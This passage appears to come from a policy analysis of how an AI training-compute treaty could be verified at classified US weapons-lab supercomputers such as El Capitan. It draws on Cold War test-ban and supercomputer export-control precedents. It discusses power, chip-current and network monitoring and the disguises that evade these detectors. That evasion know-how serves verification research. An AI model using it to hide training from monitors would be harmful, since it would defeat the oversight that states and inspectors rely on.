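The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on international inspections of Department of Energy facilities* (2025) bars the energy secretary from letting the IAEA inspect a weapons laboratory or a nuclear weapons factory without certifying to Congress that the visit will reveal no Restricted Data. The section does not mention inspectors of computers, but Congress might well apply the same test to them. A visit only to count cabinets would probably pass, but one that involved reading the code of a warhead simulation would not.

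### Measuring nuclear explosions in 1988

The Joint Verification Experiment gave American and Soviet weapons scientists access to each other's secret nuclear test sites. In 1974 the two countries had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They could not agree on how to verify the limit, and the treaty went unratified for years. In 1987 senior specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The two sides agreed to two test explosions, at which both would measure the yield and compare their methods.

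In 1988, American and Soviet teams each took their own instruments to a nuclear test in the other's country. The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), and the second at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan on 14 September. One American shipment to Semipalatinsk weighed 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes), according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. The Soviet hosts let the Americans drill a hole there with an American rig. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* put the cost of the Nevada test at $25 million, within the usual range for an American nuclear test.

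The American method, called CORRTEX, used an electrical cable buried close to the nuclear device. The shock wave crushed and shortened the cable as it spread through the rock. Instruments on the surface sent pulses down the cable and timed their return to measure how fast the shock was moving. Scientists calculated the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

After the second test, the US government said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive. The government was not neutral, because it was trying to persuade the Soviet Union to accept the method. But the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* reports that the experiment led to an agreed verification protocol and that the treaty came into force in 1990.

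This is the best precedent for letting a rival's experts measure something at a nuclear weapons site. The visitors wanted a single number, the yield, which they could measure without seeing inside the device. A limit on AI training would also apply to a single number, the total FLOP in a run. The nearest equivalent of the buried cable is an electricity meter, which shows roughly how hard a computer is working. Its readings alone cannot distinguish a warhead simulation from AI training.

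The hosts also had months to prepare and no reason to cheat, since they had scheduled both explosions for the experiment. Their cooperation therefore does not show that visitors would have caught a secret test.

### The supercomputer that India bought

Governments have tried to control the use of supercomputers since the Cold War because a machine that forecasts the weather can also help design a warhead. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two countries that made supercomputers, negotiated a plan to control supercomputer exports. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that the system worked until the mid to late 1980s. The machines were large, few were sold, and buyers needed long-term help from the manufacturer, so it was hard to obtain or run one secretly.

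India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. American officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, or that Indian scientists would use the machine for weapons. The United States first asked for Americans to operate the machine and for surprise inspections. India objected that both would infringe its sovereignty, and the talks stalled for a year. By December 1986 the United States had reportedly dropped both demands (*Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, The Christian Science Monitor).

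They also reduced the risk by selling a weaker machine. India had asked for a Cray with two processors and in October 1987 settled for one with a single processor, as the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported. The computer went to India's National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) in New Delhi, which gives its date of dedication as 25 March 1989.

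According to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996), the Cray stayed "under direct US security" until 1994, and the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. The detailed terms were secret, but this account and the 1986 report could both be true if Washington gave up American operators and kept its own security staff at the site.

The limits on users had some effect. In March 1993, the Washington Post reported that Indian aeronautical engineers could not get permission to use the weather centre's machine (reprinted in *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery*, 2021, a page on a Cray history site). A second Cray, worth $10 million, never reached India because of fears about nuclear weapons, and was in a Wisconsin factory at the time of the article.

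These accounts mention no weapons work on the weather Cray. That is some evidence that monitors can restrict how a supercomputer is used, at least if they stay on site and the machine has one main use. But the weather centre had few secrets to protect from them, whereas monitors looking for AI training at Livermore would be watching a machine that normally does secret work and is also meant to run AI.

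The restrictions also encouraged India to build computers that no American monitored. Martin and Raghuram report that India's main nuclear research centre and a defence research group developed their own supercomputers for strategic work. A state that agreed to strict monitoring of one machine under an AI treaty could likewise move sensitive work to an undeclared one.

### What the safeguard plans required

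The US government later set out its standard conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. A buyer in a country of concern had to sign a plan before the exporter could get a licence. Among other things, the buyer promised to:

- use the computer only for approved purposes, and never for nuclear explosives or missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction
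- get permission before moving the machine, making it faster or letting people use it remotely
- approve each user, monitor security around the clock and remove any program that broke the licence conditions
- keep records of use for at least two years
- let US officials inspect the site at short notice and examine its programs, usage logs and list of users

On paper, this arrangement came close to what an AI inspector would want, but the buyer's own security staff did the daily monitoring and kept the logs. A buyer who wanted to cheat could tell them to ignore a forbidden program, and the United States would have to detect it during a visit.

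In 1991 a joint study by the American and Russian academies of sciences proposed a similar plan for computers sold to Russia, with looser export controls and American officials reading detailed usage logs from the machines. Johnston describes reading the logs as a confidence-building measure against military use. The disputes of the next few years were about which Russian laboratories had the machines, which American officials did not know.

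### Sales to Russian weapons laboratories

In October 1996 the Clinton administration refused to let Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories buy American supercomputers. Russian officials said they needed the computers to keep existing warheads safe and reliable without test explosions, the same purpose American laboratories give for theirs. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*, American experts feared the machines would help improve the Russian arsenal.

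Four months later Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian minister of atomic energy, announced that his ministry had obtained several American computers anyway. Silicon Graphics had sold them without a licence to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two warhead design laboratories. The company said it had not recognised the buyer's formal name and that Russian officials had told it the computers were for environmental science. Johnston points out that the laboratory's website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives and that a US Commerce Department handbook listed it as a weapons design site.

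IBM's Russian subsidiary had also sold computers illegally to the other design laboratory, Arzamas-16. It pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 violations of export law and paid the maximum fine, $8.5 million.

The Silicon Graphics sale shows how little routine monitoring there was. Since 1996, exporters had been able to sell computers that performed up to 7 billion operations a second to civilian buyers in Russia and China without a licence, and had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project, told Congress that without Mikhailov's boasting "we probably wouldn't know about these sales today".

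A case in China turned out better for the Americans. The Cox Committee's *Chapter 3 Contents* (1999), part of a congressional investigation into Chinese acquisition of American technology, describes a Sun Microsystems computer that a Hong Kong reseller sold to a scientific institute in December 1996. Before delivery, the computer was resold to an institute in Changsha. China's trade ministry said this institute did not exist and identified the real buyer as a company with military ties. An American export official asked the embassy in Beijing about the institute and passed the answer to Sun, which got the machine back in November 1997. Officials found the machine by checking a name and address and did not need to examine what it ran.

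### Visits after delivery

Congress responded to these cases with a defence law in November 1997. The law required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer faster than 2 billion operations a second to about 50 countries of concern, and required the Commerce Department to check each of these computers after delivery.

*Export Controls* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, describes the visits. The Commerce Department sent pairs of agents on trips of two or three weeks, or used officials at American embassies. They noted the computer's serial number, looked for upgrades, asked who had remote access, and considered whether security was suspiciously strict for a business. If they saw the machine and noticed nothing inconsistent with its stated purpose, they recorded a favourable result.

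The table shows the results for computers exported in the law's first year.

| Country | Computers exported | Checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| 15 other countries | 55 | 20 | 36% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

All 104 completed checks were favourable. In another case, still under investigation, officials found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military customer. The visits could therefore reveal that a computer had reached the wrong owner. This would help trace missing chips but add little at Livermore, where El Capitan's owner is already known.

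China accounts for most of the gap. It had long refused such visits as an infringement of its sovereignty, then signed an arrangement in June 1998 with strict conditions. *Export Controls*, GAO's testimony to the Senate (Johnson, 2000), lists them. China would decide whether and when to act on an American request. A Chinese ministry would carry out any check, and American diplomats could attend only by invitation. China would allow no check after the computer had been in the country for six months. The Cox Committee considered the arrangement useless.

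China was not the only country to resist visits. GAO found that Britain, Germany and France did not let American officials make these checks, but carried them out themselves and sent the United States the results. Allies might accept such reports from each other, but the United States and China would be unlikely to do so for a limit on AI training.

Access to secret sites was harder still. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* quotes an official of Cray, the manufacturer, who said American reviewers rejected one sale because the computer "was going into a black hole". American staff could not have entered the site to check it. The sale went ahead without that check after the United States raised its speed threshold, because a machine of that speed no longer needed a safeguard plan.

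### Why the visits could not establish use

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) concluded that officials' visits usually verified a computer's location but not its use. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories told the auditors that it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used. The visiting officials had no special computer training. They could have learned more by examining the computer's internal data, but GAO said this would be costly and intrusive and would need expert analysis.

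The stronger checks in the safeguard plans were hardly used. Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed computer logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They saw enforcing the plans as the exporter's job. GAO's finding is therefore good evidence that an untrained official cannot tell how a computer is being used by looking at it, but much weaker evidence about what a team of specialists could do with full access to the logs and programs.

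Even specialists might disagree about what a program was for. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* reports that calculations for an aircraft can be hard to tell from calculations for a missile. When Cray wanted to sell a supercomputer to Israel for university scientists, an American official objected that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access". The Energy Department switched its vote to support the sale because it thought scientists who wanted to work on a bomb would be more likely to use smaller computers, where they were less likely to be caught.

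Engineers tried to build safeguards into the computers. The Cox Committee describes several devices under development in 1994, including an operating system that would run only approved programs and a sealed recorder like an aircraft's black box. Another system would have disabled the computer unless the manufacturer renewed its software at fixed times. None had proved at once cheap, hard to defeat and sensitive enough to detect most violations. Some current proposals for AI chips use similar ideas.

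Confirming a computer's size was easier, but inspectors had to do it repeatedly. IBM installed a machine at an Indian research institute in 1994 and had made it about four times faster by June 1997, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?*. Chinese customers reportedly bought computers just below the licensing threshold and added processors afterwards. In either case, a declaration of the machine as delivered would soon have been wrong.

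Then ordinary computers became good enough to replace the controlled ones. In April 1998 Los Alamos scientists spent four days and $150,000 connecting 70 ordinary processors into a machine called Avalon. By the export rules' measure, it was more than five times as fast as the limit for unlicensed sales to civilian buyers in China. In December 2000 GAO's *Export Controls* said that controlling individual machines was ineffective because countries could link many smaller ones. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this weakness by counting whole clusters.

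### What the laboratories knew about their own machines

An inspector checking how a supercomputer was used would depend heavily on the owner's records, and in the 1990s these were sometimes poor even in the United States. In 1998 GAO audited supercomputers at seven Energy Department laboratories. The machines had cost more than $800 million to buy and run over four years. GAO found that the department did not monitor how much they were used, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (1998). This is a rare case of outsiders reviewing the use of national laboratory supercomputers, although the auditors worked for the same government as the laboratories.

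When foreign researchers used their computers, American weapons laboratories faced the same problem that American inspectors faced abroad. The Cox Committee said the laboratories could not rule out that Chinese intelligence was using the machines to design weapons, because they had no effective system for auditing the researchers' programs.

The location and serial-number checks would transfer fairly easily to El Capitan, whose address and number of chips are already public. To check how the machine is used, inspectors would need reliable logs and permission to read them, and that permission would be much harder to give than it was at a weather centre because of Restricted Data. The inspecting country would also have less leverage over the host. The United States could refuse to sell India a second Cray, but it has no comparable leverage over a Chinese laboratory that makes its own chips,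 nor does China have any over Livermore.

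## What would it take to declare and check a classified machine?

The United States could declare El Capitan's location and chip count while revealing little that it has not already published. Proving that nobody had used the machine for a forbidden training run would be much harder, because its main work is simulating warheads, and foreign inspectors are not allowed to see those simulations. Some proposed checks measure electricity or network traffic instead of reading code. But in the experiments published by late November 2026, researchers tried these checks only on small numbers of chips or on simulated data centres, not on a supercomputer that runs both weapons simulations and AI training.

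### What each level of declaration would reveal

Declaring that El Capitan exists would tell China nothing new, but declaring an unannounced machine would reveal its existence. For sensitive facilities, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest a gradual approach. The state would write an entry listing the machine's location and contents, keep it secret, and give the other parties a hash of it, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the entry. When the state later revealed the entry, the other parties could check it against the hash. The entry could still have been false from the start, so the method works best if the other parties can have some entries revealed early.

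A declaration of capacity would resolve a 3% difference between Livermore's two published chip counts for El Capitan. Both counts imply 512 chips per cabinet, so a visitor could tell which was right by counting the cabinets and opening a few. The declared serial numbers would help other states trace shipments, but neither they nor a diagram of the connections would reveal anything about warheads.

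A declaration of workload could reveal much more, depending on its detail. Declaring the percentage of each year's computing used for AI would probably be harmless. But a list of jobs, with the chips and hours each one used, might show that the laboratory had suddenly run many large simulations, and a rival could guess that the laboratory had found a problem with a warhead. The most detailed declaration would include the programs and their data, much of which is Restricted Data.

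### Why re-running the work would expose secrets

Under the accounting method that Baker and colleagues propose, a stricter limit on AI would require a laboratory to explain more of its weapons work. On El Capitan, a run at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take 16 hours, or 0.18% of a year, so the United States would have to explain more than 99.8% of the machine's time. If the limit were 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a run at the limit would take 66 days, and explaining about 82% of the machine's time would be enough.

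An explanation is useful only if the other side can test it. The usual proposal is to re-run part of the declared work. The operator keeps records of each job, including the program, the data and copies of intermediate results. The verifier picks records at random, repeats those parts of the work in a separate data centre that both sides trust, and checks that the results match the records.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the chance of catching a false record. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Suppose each record covers the same amount of El Capitan's time, and the laboratory has disguised one 16-hour training run as simulation. The verifier would need about 1,700 checks for a 95% chance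 of finding it. About three of the checked records would be false. The rest would cover real work, mostly weapons simulation, all of which the verifier would have to repeat.

To repeat a warhead simulation, the trusted data centre would need the weapons code, the material properties and the shape of the device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that re-running requires access to code, and compares how sensitive a government's AI code is to how sensitive the location of its nuclear weapons is. In principle the data centre could report only whether the results matched. But China would trust that answer only if it had examined the hardware, and the United States would then have to load its warhead designs onto computers that Chinese engineers had examined.

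Baker and colleagues discuss non-AI work in a short appendix to their RAND paper. The owner could move the work to chips that are poor at AI, or do the same task with neural networks and have it checked as AI. The verifier could instead use a test designed for that kind of non-AI program, classify the work as non-AI from its code or its pattern of data movement, or look at the work directly if it is not sensitive.

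Few of these options suit El Capitan as it stands. Its chips are good at AI, its work is sensitive, and Baker and colleagues do not offer a finished test for physics codes. If a secret simulation used neural networks, it would involve secret AI training. The remaining option is workload classification, and since the code is secret, inspectors would have to rely on signals they could measure from outside.

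### What electricity can show

An electricity meter, the simplest sensor, would reveal about as much as a list of job times. Measuring heat would provide a check on the meter, because almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. If the cooling system removes more heat than the metered electricity would produce, the site may have another power supply.

It is difficult to calculate how many operations a chip has performed from the energy it used, because the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this variation on NVIDIA A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and found that, in the worst case, a meter alone could not rule out hidden work as large as a chip's entire declared capacity. With the tightest extra restrictions they considered, including re-running the declared work, the unexplained share fell to about 6%.

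Even 6% would be too much for a strict treaty. On El Capitan, that would be about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> 16-bit operations a year, just below 10<sup>26</sup> but 80 times the draft's ceiling. The laboratory would also have to let someone re-run its weapons codes to get the figure down to 6%. Numerical precision was the largest source of uncertainty in the experiment, and it might matter even more at Livermore, where the declared simulations and a hidden training run would use very different precisions.

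Other researchers look for the pattern of training instead of the total. In each training step, thousands of chips calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. The cycle repeats about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) describe a program they wrote to look for this cycle in a whole building's power readings, taken at least twice a second. They had no readings from a real data centre, so they tested the program on simulated ones. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the program detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods.

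The most effective disguise escaped detection for a full day in 13% of simulated runs, but it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. If the same overhead applied on El Capitan, a 16-hour run would take about 31 hours.

False alarms are a bigger worry at a weapons laboratory. The study compared training with an AI service answering users, and the service's power use has no steady cycle. Kimpson and colleagues warn that other repetitive computing can set off the detector. A warhead simulation also alternates between calculating and exchanging results, so it might look like training if each step took about a second. The laboratory could then explain the alarm to inspectors only by describing the simulation.

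### Measurements on individual chips

A sensor on a single chip's power cable gives a much clearer signal than a building's meter. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current drawn by one NVIDIA H200 in five-second samples while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their software sorted the samples into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models new to the software. Training stood out mainly through a drop in power when the program updated the model's parameters, because the chip then spends more time moving data.

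Disguises reduced the software's accuracy. After being trained on other disguises, it still detected at least 99% of samples for three of the four disguises tested, but only 48% to 88% for the hardest. An additional rule raised detection of the hardest to at least 98%. All four disguises slowed the training they hid, by 28% to 69%.

Chips also report their own power use, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these readings, taken once a second on nine types of NVIDIA chip, to tell training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Of its 1,404 test runs, 65 were scientific computing, such as simulations of many bodies attracting one another, which makes the tests more relevant to a weapons laboratory than most. Accuracy was between 43% and 87% on the hardest unfamiliar cases, including disguised training. The readings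 also pass through hardware and software that the owner controls, so the method depends on protecting the readings from tampering.

Neither experiment used El Capitan's AMD chips, which combine ordinary processor cores and a GPU in one package, so a sensor would measure both at once. A laboratory might also object to a sensor that records millions of values a second. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to recover the structure and parameters of neural networks. Nuclear officials would want strong evidence that no one could recover a weapons code in the same way.

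Another approach is for inspectors to record the electrical signature of each approved program and later look for anything that does not match. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with a small language model. The system detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

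This approach is attractive for a weapons laboratory because nobody has to know in advance what forbidden work would look like. But the recordings must be complete and honest. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the system raised an alarm almost continuously whenever the chip was idle. A laboratory's new simulation would cause similar false alarms until inspectors had recorded it. The failure was worse when the recordings included training, because the system could then miss later training without any sign of a fault.

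Someone therefore has to confirm that the program is a simulation while inspectors record it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* proposes that an inspector read the code once, during the recording, and then monitor only power use. This is far less intrusive than repeatedly re-running the program, but for a warhead simulation even one reading would expose Restricted Data.

The number of false alarms also grows with the number of chips. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but if that rate applied to each of El Capitan's 45,000 chips, inspectors would receive about 5,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips that seemed to be training together. This is reasonable for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because it would take years on a few dozen chips.

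### Network taps and limits on the hardware

A network tap copies or records the data passing along a cable. Cankaya and colleagues designed one for the boundary between a data centre and the outside world. Their device would compute a hash of everything that entered or left, and the verifier would receive only the hashes. An optical splitter on the outgoing fibre would let the owner confirm that nothing else was leaving. If the verifier later questioned a hash, the owner would have to produce the original data and replay the work in a secure facility.

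The design assumes that a company serves AI models to customers, so the results of any hidden work must leave the building to be useful. A weapons laboratory could train a model on a classified machine and use it there, and a tap at the boundary would record nothing suspicious. Taps on the links between chips would show more, but on El Capitan those links carry the intermediate results of warhead simulations. Even if inspectors received only hashes, any challenge would raise the problem of re-running the work again.

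Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* describes groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links within each group and slow links between them. The slow links could carry a chatbot's text but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would check the cables and switches without needing access to code.

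On El Capitan, the same limit would obstruct large simulations, whose processors also have to exchange data constantly. The limit would not fully enforce the draft treaty's ceiling either, because a single group of 128 El Capitan chips, at 40% of peak speed, could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 230 days.

A limit on precision would do less harm to the simulations. A secure processor beside the chip could, in theory, allow only listed types of operation and block the fast low-precision arithmetic used for AI. If El Capitan had to train at its ordinary 64-bit speed, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take about ten and a half days instead of 16 hours, and one of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take nearly three years. The restriction would slow small forbidden runs and make the largest ones unattractive, but it would also slow the laboratory's permitted AI models on the same chips.

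### Sealed devices that answer yes or no

A sealed analysis device is the only one of these methods that might settle the conflict entirely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* describes a version in which a secure processor sits in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. The processor could count operations, examine the chip's memory and compare the contents with the declared work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) extends the idea to government and military data centres with no outside connection. Only a short statement of compliance would leave the site, for example that no training run had exceeded the limit.

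The device would have access to Restricted Data, but the verifier would learn only its answer. Both governments would have to trust it. The United States would worry that a hidden component was storing or transmitting secrets, and China would worry that the device always answered yes. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of hardware checks that found no single technique good enough against a highly capable state. They designed their own tap so that it wouldn't need a processor both sides trust, but a tap's task is much simpler than analysing a weapons code.

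Some sealed devices are designed to destroy the chip if anyone tampers with the case. A laboratory that regularly replaces faulty parts would be reluctant to have 45,000 such cases in the machine it uses to assess the nuclear stockpile. A sealed device also provides no information about computers that do not contain one, so other states would still have to search for undeclared machines.

The table sets out how far each method had developed by late 2026.

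| Method | Stage of development | Tests involving non-AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Counting cabinets and reading serial numbers | usable now | not needed |
| Ordinary electricity meter | usable now | not a test of what is running |
| Training detector for a building's meter | tested on simulated data | main comparison was with AI inference |
| Current sensor on a chip | tested on one H200 | 25 types of task |
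| Chips' own readings | tested on nine NVIDIA types, without tamper protection | 185 runs, 65 of them scientific |
| Limits on links between chips | proposal using modified existing equipment | none reported |
| Tap that records only hashes | design | none |
| Sealed analysis device | design | none |

### When a simulation trains a neural network

Even a perfect detector of AI training would not be enough to check a declaration, because weapons simulations may also involve AI training. To save time, scientists can replace a slow part of a simulation with a surrogate model, a neural network trained on many runs of the full calculation to approximate its results. Guo and colleagues did this for their flame simulation on OceanLight, and a weapons laboratory has the same reason to do it.

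Training a surrogate is AI training by the definitions researchers use. Kimpson, like Gargiulo and Kulp, counts a recording as training if it contains one complete update of the model's parameters, however small the model. An alarm caused by a surrogate would therefore be correct, but it would not show whether the network predicted the pressure in a piece of metal or the next word in a sentence. The quickest way to find out would be to inspect the training data, which for a warhead surrogate would be Restricted Data.

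If a treaty exempted surrogates by purpose, an outsider could not confirm the purpose without seeing the data. An exemption for small networks would not cover all scientific networks, because some are large. The speed test that Zhou and colleagues ran on their largest model alone used nearly a third of the 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP that would trigger a report under the draft treaty.

Counting chips and hours might work better, because it sets an upper limit on training compute without revealing what a network does. At full 16-bit speed, 100 of El Capitan's chips could perform about 8.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in a day. The laboratory could set aside 100 chips for surrogates and limit each training run to a day, which would keep every 16-bit run below the reporting threshold. Inspectors would check only that no chips had been added to the group and that its links to the rest of the machine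 stayed closed during training.

The rule would also need a yearly limit, because someone could save a model at the end of one day and continue training it the next. At 40% of peak speed, the same 100 chips would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about ten months. The rule also wouldn't help with programs that retrain a surrogate while the simulation is running, since the two kinds of work then share the same chips and hours. The laboratory would have to change how it writes those programs, or the treaty would have to allow some training that nobody outside the laboratory could identify.

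### Who would inspect, and whom would they interview?

A foreign government has the least reason to believe the people best able to understand a weapons computer. The table compares three possible groups of inspectors at Livermore.

| Inspectors | What they could plausibly examine | Confidence for China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese officials | cabinets, cables, meters they supplied themselves | high for size, low for use |
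| International staff | the same, perhaps with longer visits and more sensors | moderate, if China trusts the organisation |
| Americans with security clearances | everything, including code and data | low, unless something else supports their report |

Foreign visitors might be less of a problem in the computer hall than elsewhere on the site. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspector learns little from seeing AI hardware, whereas a glance at an advanced weapon can reveal a lot. They therefore advise states to keep AI hardware away from sensitive sites. At Livermore, the United States would have to plan a route for inspectors that avoided the weapons buildings. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows lighter monitoring at sensitive sites, but they still expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to chips at first. They also list leaks of sensitive information among the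 treaty's risks.

International staff could make inspections easier to start. Harack and colleagues suggest that a neutral organisation might carry out the first inspections, with the rival state gradually taking over. The rival could at first receive inspection reports after a long delay, which would shorten as both sides gained experience. Neutral staff could stay longer or install more sensors, but they still could not read the weapons codes, because US law protects Restricted Data from international officials as well as Chinese ones.

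Americans with security clearances could identify the programs running on a classified machine. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) mentions a domestic model, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Similar inspectors at Livermore could confirm that a program was a simulation while foreign colleagues recorded its electrical signature. China would then have its own evidence for everything except the initial identification, so a dishonest American government would cheat at that step.

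Inspectors might expose such a lie by questioning operators separately about what ran on a particular day and comparing their answers with the meter readings. Scher suggests that officials from the operator's own country could oversee these interviews to prevent abuse. At a weapons laboratory, those officials would almost certainly insist on being present to protect secrets, and an employee who knew of a violation would be unlikely to mention it in front of them.

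Researchers disagree about how much people would reveal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* expects interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues are the most sceptical about secret government work, because a state can choose loyal staff, hide the project from everyone else and threaten those who might talk. They conclude that whistleblower programmes may help in open fields such as academic research, but not in militaries or secret projects. Their view seems more realistic for Livermore, particularly for a 16-hour run that would need few people.

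Combining methods can still help if they fail for different reasons. Harack and colleagues give the example of two checks, one that a cheat would escape 20% of the time and another 5% of the time. If the checks are independent, the chance of escaping both is 1%. A foreign-owned meter and an interview with an operator come close to being independent, since the laboratory controls only the operator. An interview and a report by cleared American inspectors do not, because the same government could influence both.

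Any arrangement at Livermore would also have to work for American inspectors in China. If the United States allowed only its own cleared staff to read weapons codes, China could do the same at its weapons academy, and American inspectors would have to accept a Chinese official's word that a recorded program was a simulation. They would also start with less information than Chinese inspectors at Livermore, because El Capitan's size is public and there is no public figure for the academy's largest machine, which may not be in the same class.

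## What would follow if classified machines were excluded?

Excluding the machines that the American weapons laboratories are known to have would remove about 0.3% of the world's AI computing power from an agreement. This would matter little if the agreement set a loose limit on training, but a great deal if the limit were strict. An exclusion with no fixed size would be riskier, because a state could keep adding machines to it and other states could not tell a lawful secret computer from a forbidden one.

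### The case for leaving them out

The states most likely to insist on secrecy are also the ones an agreement most needs. Scher and colleagues expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons, to join only if a treaty suits their national security interests. Congress has already barred inspectors from American weapons sites under a nuclear protocol that the United States signed voluntarily. Harack and colleagues also expect severe political obstacles to verification in sensitive fields such as weapons, but they are discussing detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, which are harder to inspect than a computer hall.

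The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a precedent for leaving out the hardest part of a problem. It did not ban underground nuclear tests because, as Scher and colleagues note, they were difficult to detect. The omission made a treaty possible. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere, but their weapons programmes shifted to underground tests.

The known laboratory machines are also small compared with the uncertainty in any estimate of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, held between 811,000 and 866,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. CoreWeave is a public company that discloses a lot about its equipment, yet that range spans 55,000 H100-equivalents, which is about the combined capacity of all the weapons laboratories' known machines.

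Declaring El Capitan would tell China little new. For less famous machines, an openly agreed exclusion might be safer than requiring governments to declare them. A government that could not exclude a secret computer might leave it off the register, and a rival that found it could mistake a warhead-simulation computer for a forbidden AI project.

How much an excluded machine could do depends on the agreement's training limit. Of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set a limit: one at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, one at 10<sup>25</sup> and two at 10<sup>27</sup>. El Capitan, if used only for training, would reach the lowest limit in about 16 hours and the highest in about 1.8 years. An agreement with the highest limit could exclude El Capitan with little risk, at least for the first year or two.

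### Why a small share can be too much

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the world's stock of chips doubled, El Capitan's share would halve, but the machine could train a forbidden model just as quickly.

The amount of computation needed for a dangerous model is also likely to fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has dropped threefold each year. If that continued, a model that would take El Capitan 1.8 years to train with today's methods would take about seven months with next year's methods and about ten weeks with the following year's. Their treaty would restrict the research behind this trend, but members of an agreement that limited only computing power would have to reconsider any exclusion every year or two.

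Excluding classified machines could also make inspections elsewhere ineffective. Baker and colleagues point out that a state trying to avoid detection will choose the route that inspectors check least well. If inspectors would catch 95% of forbidden runs at commercial data centres but none at an excluded laboratory, a cheating government would use the laboratory, and better sensors at the commercial sites would make no difference. The government might hesitate if the run would interrupt urgent weapons work. But it could also do most of the run at the laboratory and the rest at a declared site, keeping the declared site's portion small enough that inspectors wouldn't notice.

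The excluded stock might not stay small either. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a deal to deploy advanced AI systems in the Pentagon's classified environments, so the weapons laboratories are not the only customers for commercial AI on classified computers. If an exclusion covered all classified computing, each such contract could take more chips out of the agreement. The government could also take chips out by moving an existing machine to classified work, without buying any new ones. Solstice, the AI supercomputer planned for Argonne, would have more than four times the capacity of all the weapons laboratories' known machines. Moving it to classified work would make the excluded total more than five times as large.

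In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that states probably did not yet run large secret AI facilities, but warned that governments might build some as they came to understand how advanced AI could affect the balance of power. Excluding classified machines without an upper limit would let a government legally hide such a project.

Even two honest governments could come to distrust each other. Scher and colleagues predict that the United States and China will each assume the other is hiding chips. If both excluded their classified machines, each would be right that the other had machines nobody could inspect. A government that believed its rival was training a forbidden model on those machines would be tempted to train one too, even if the belief was false.

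### Chip accounting with an excluded number

Chip accounting can limit this uncertainty if states say how many chips they have excluded. The calculation is simple:

unexplained chips = chips produced − chips declared − chips excluded

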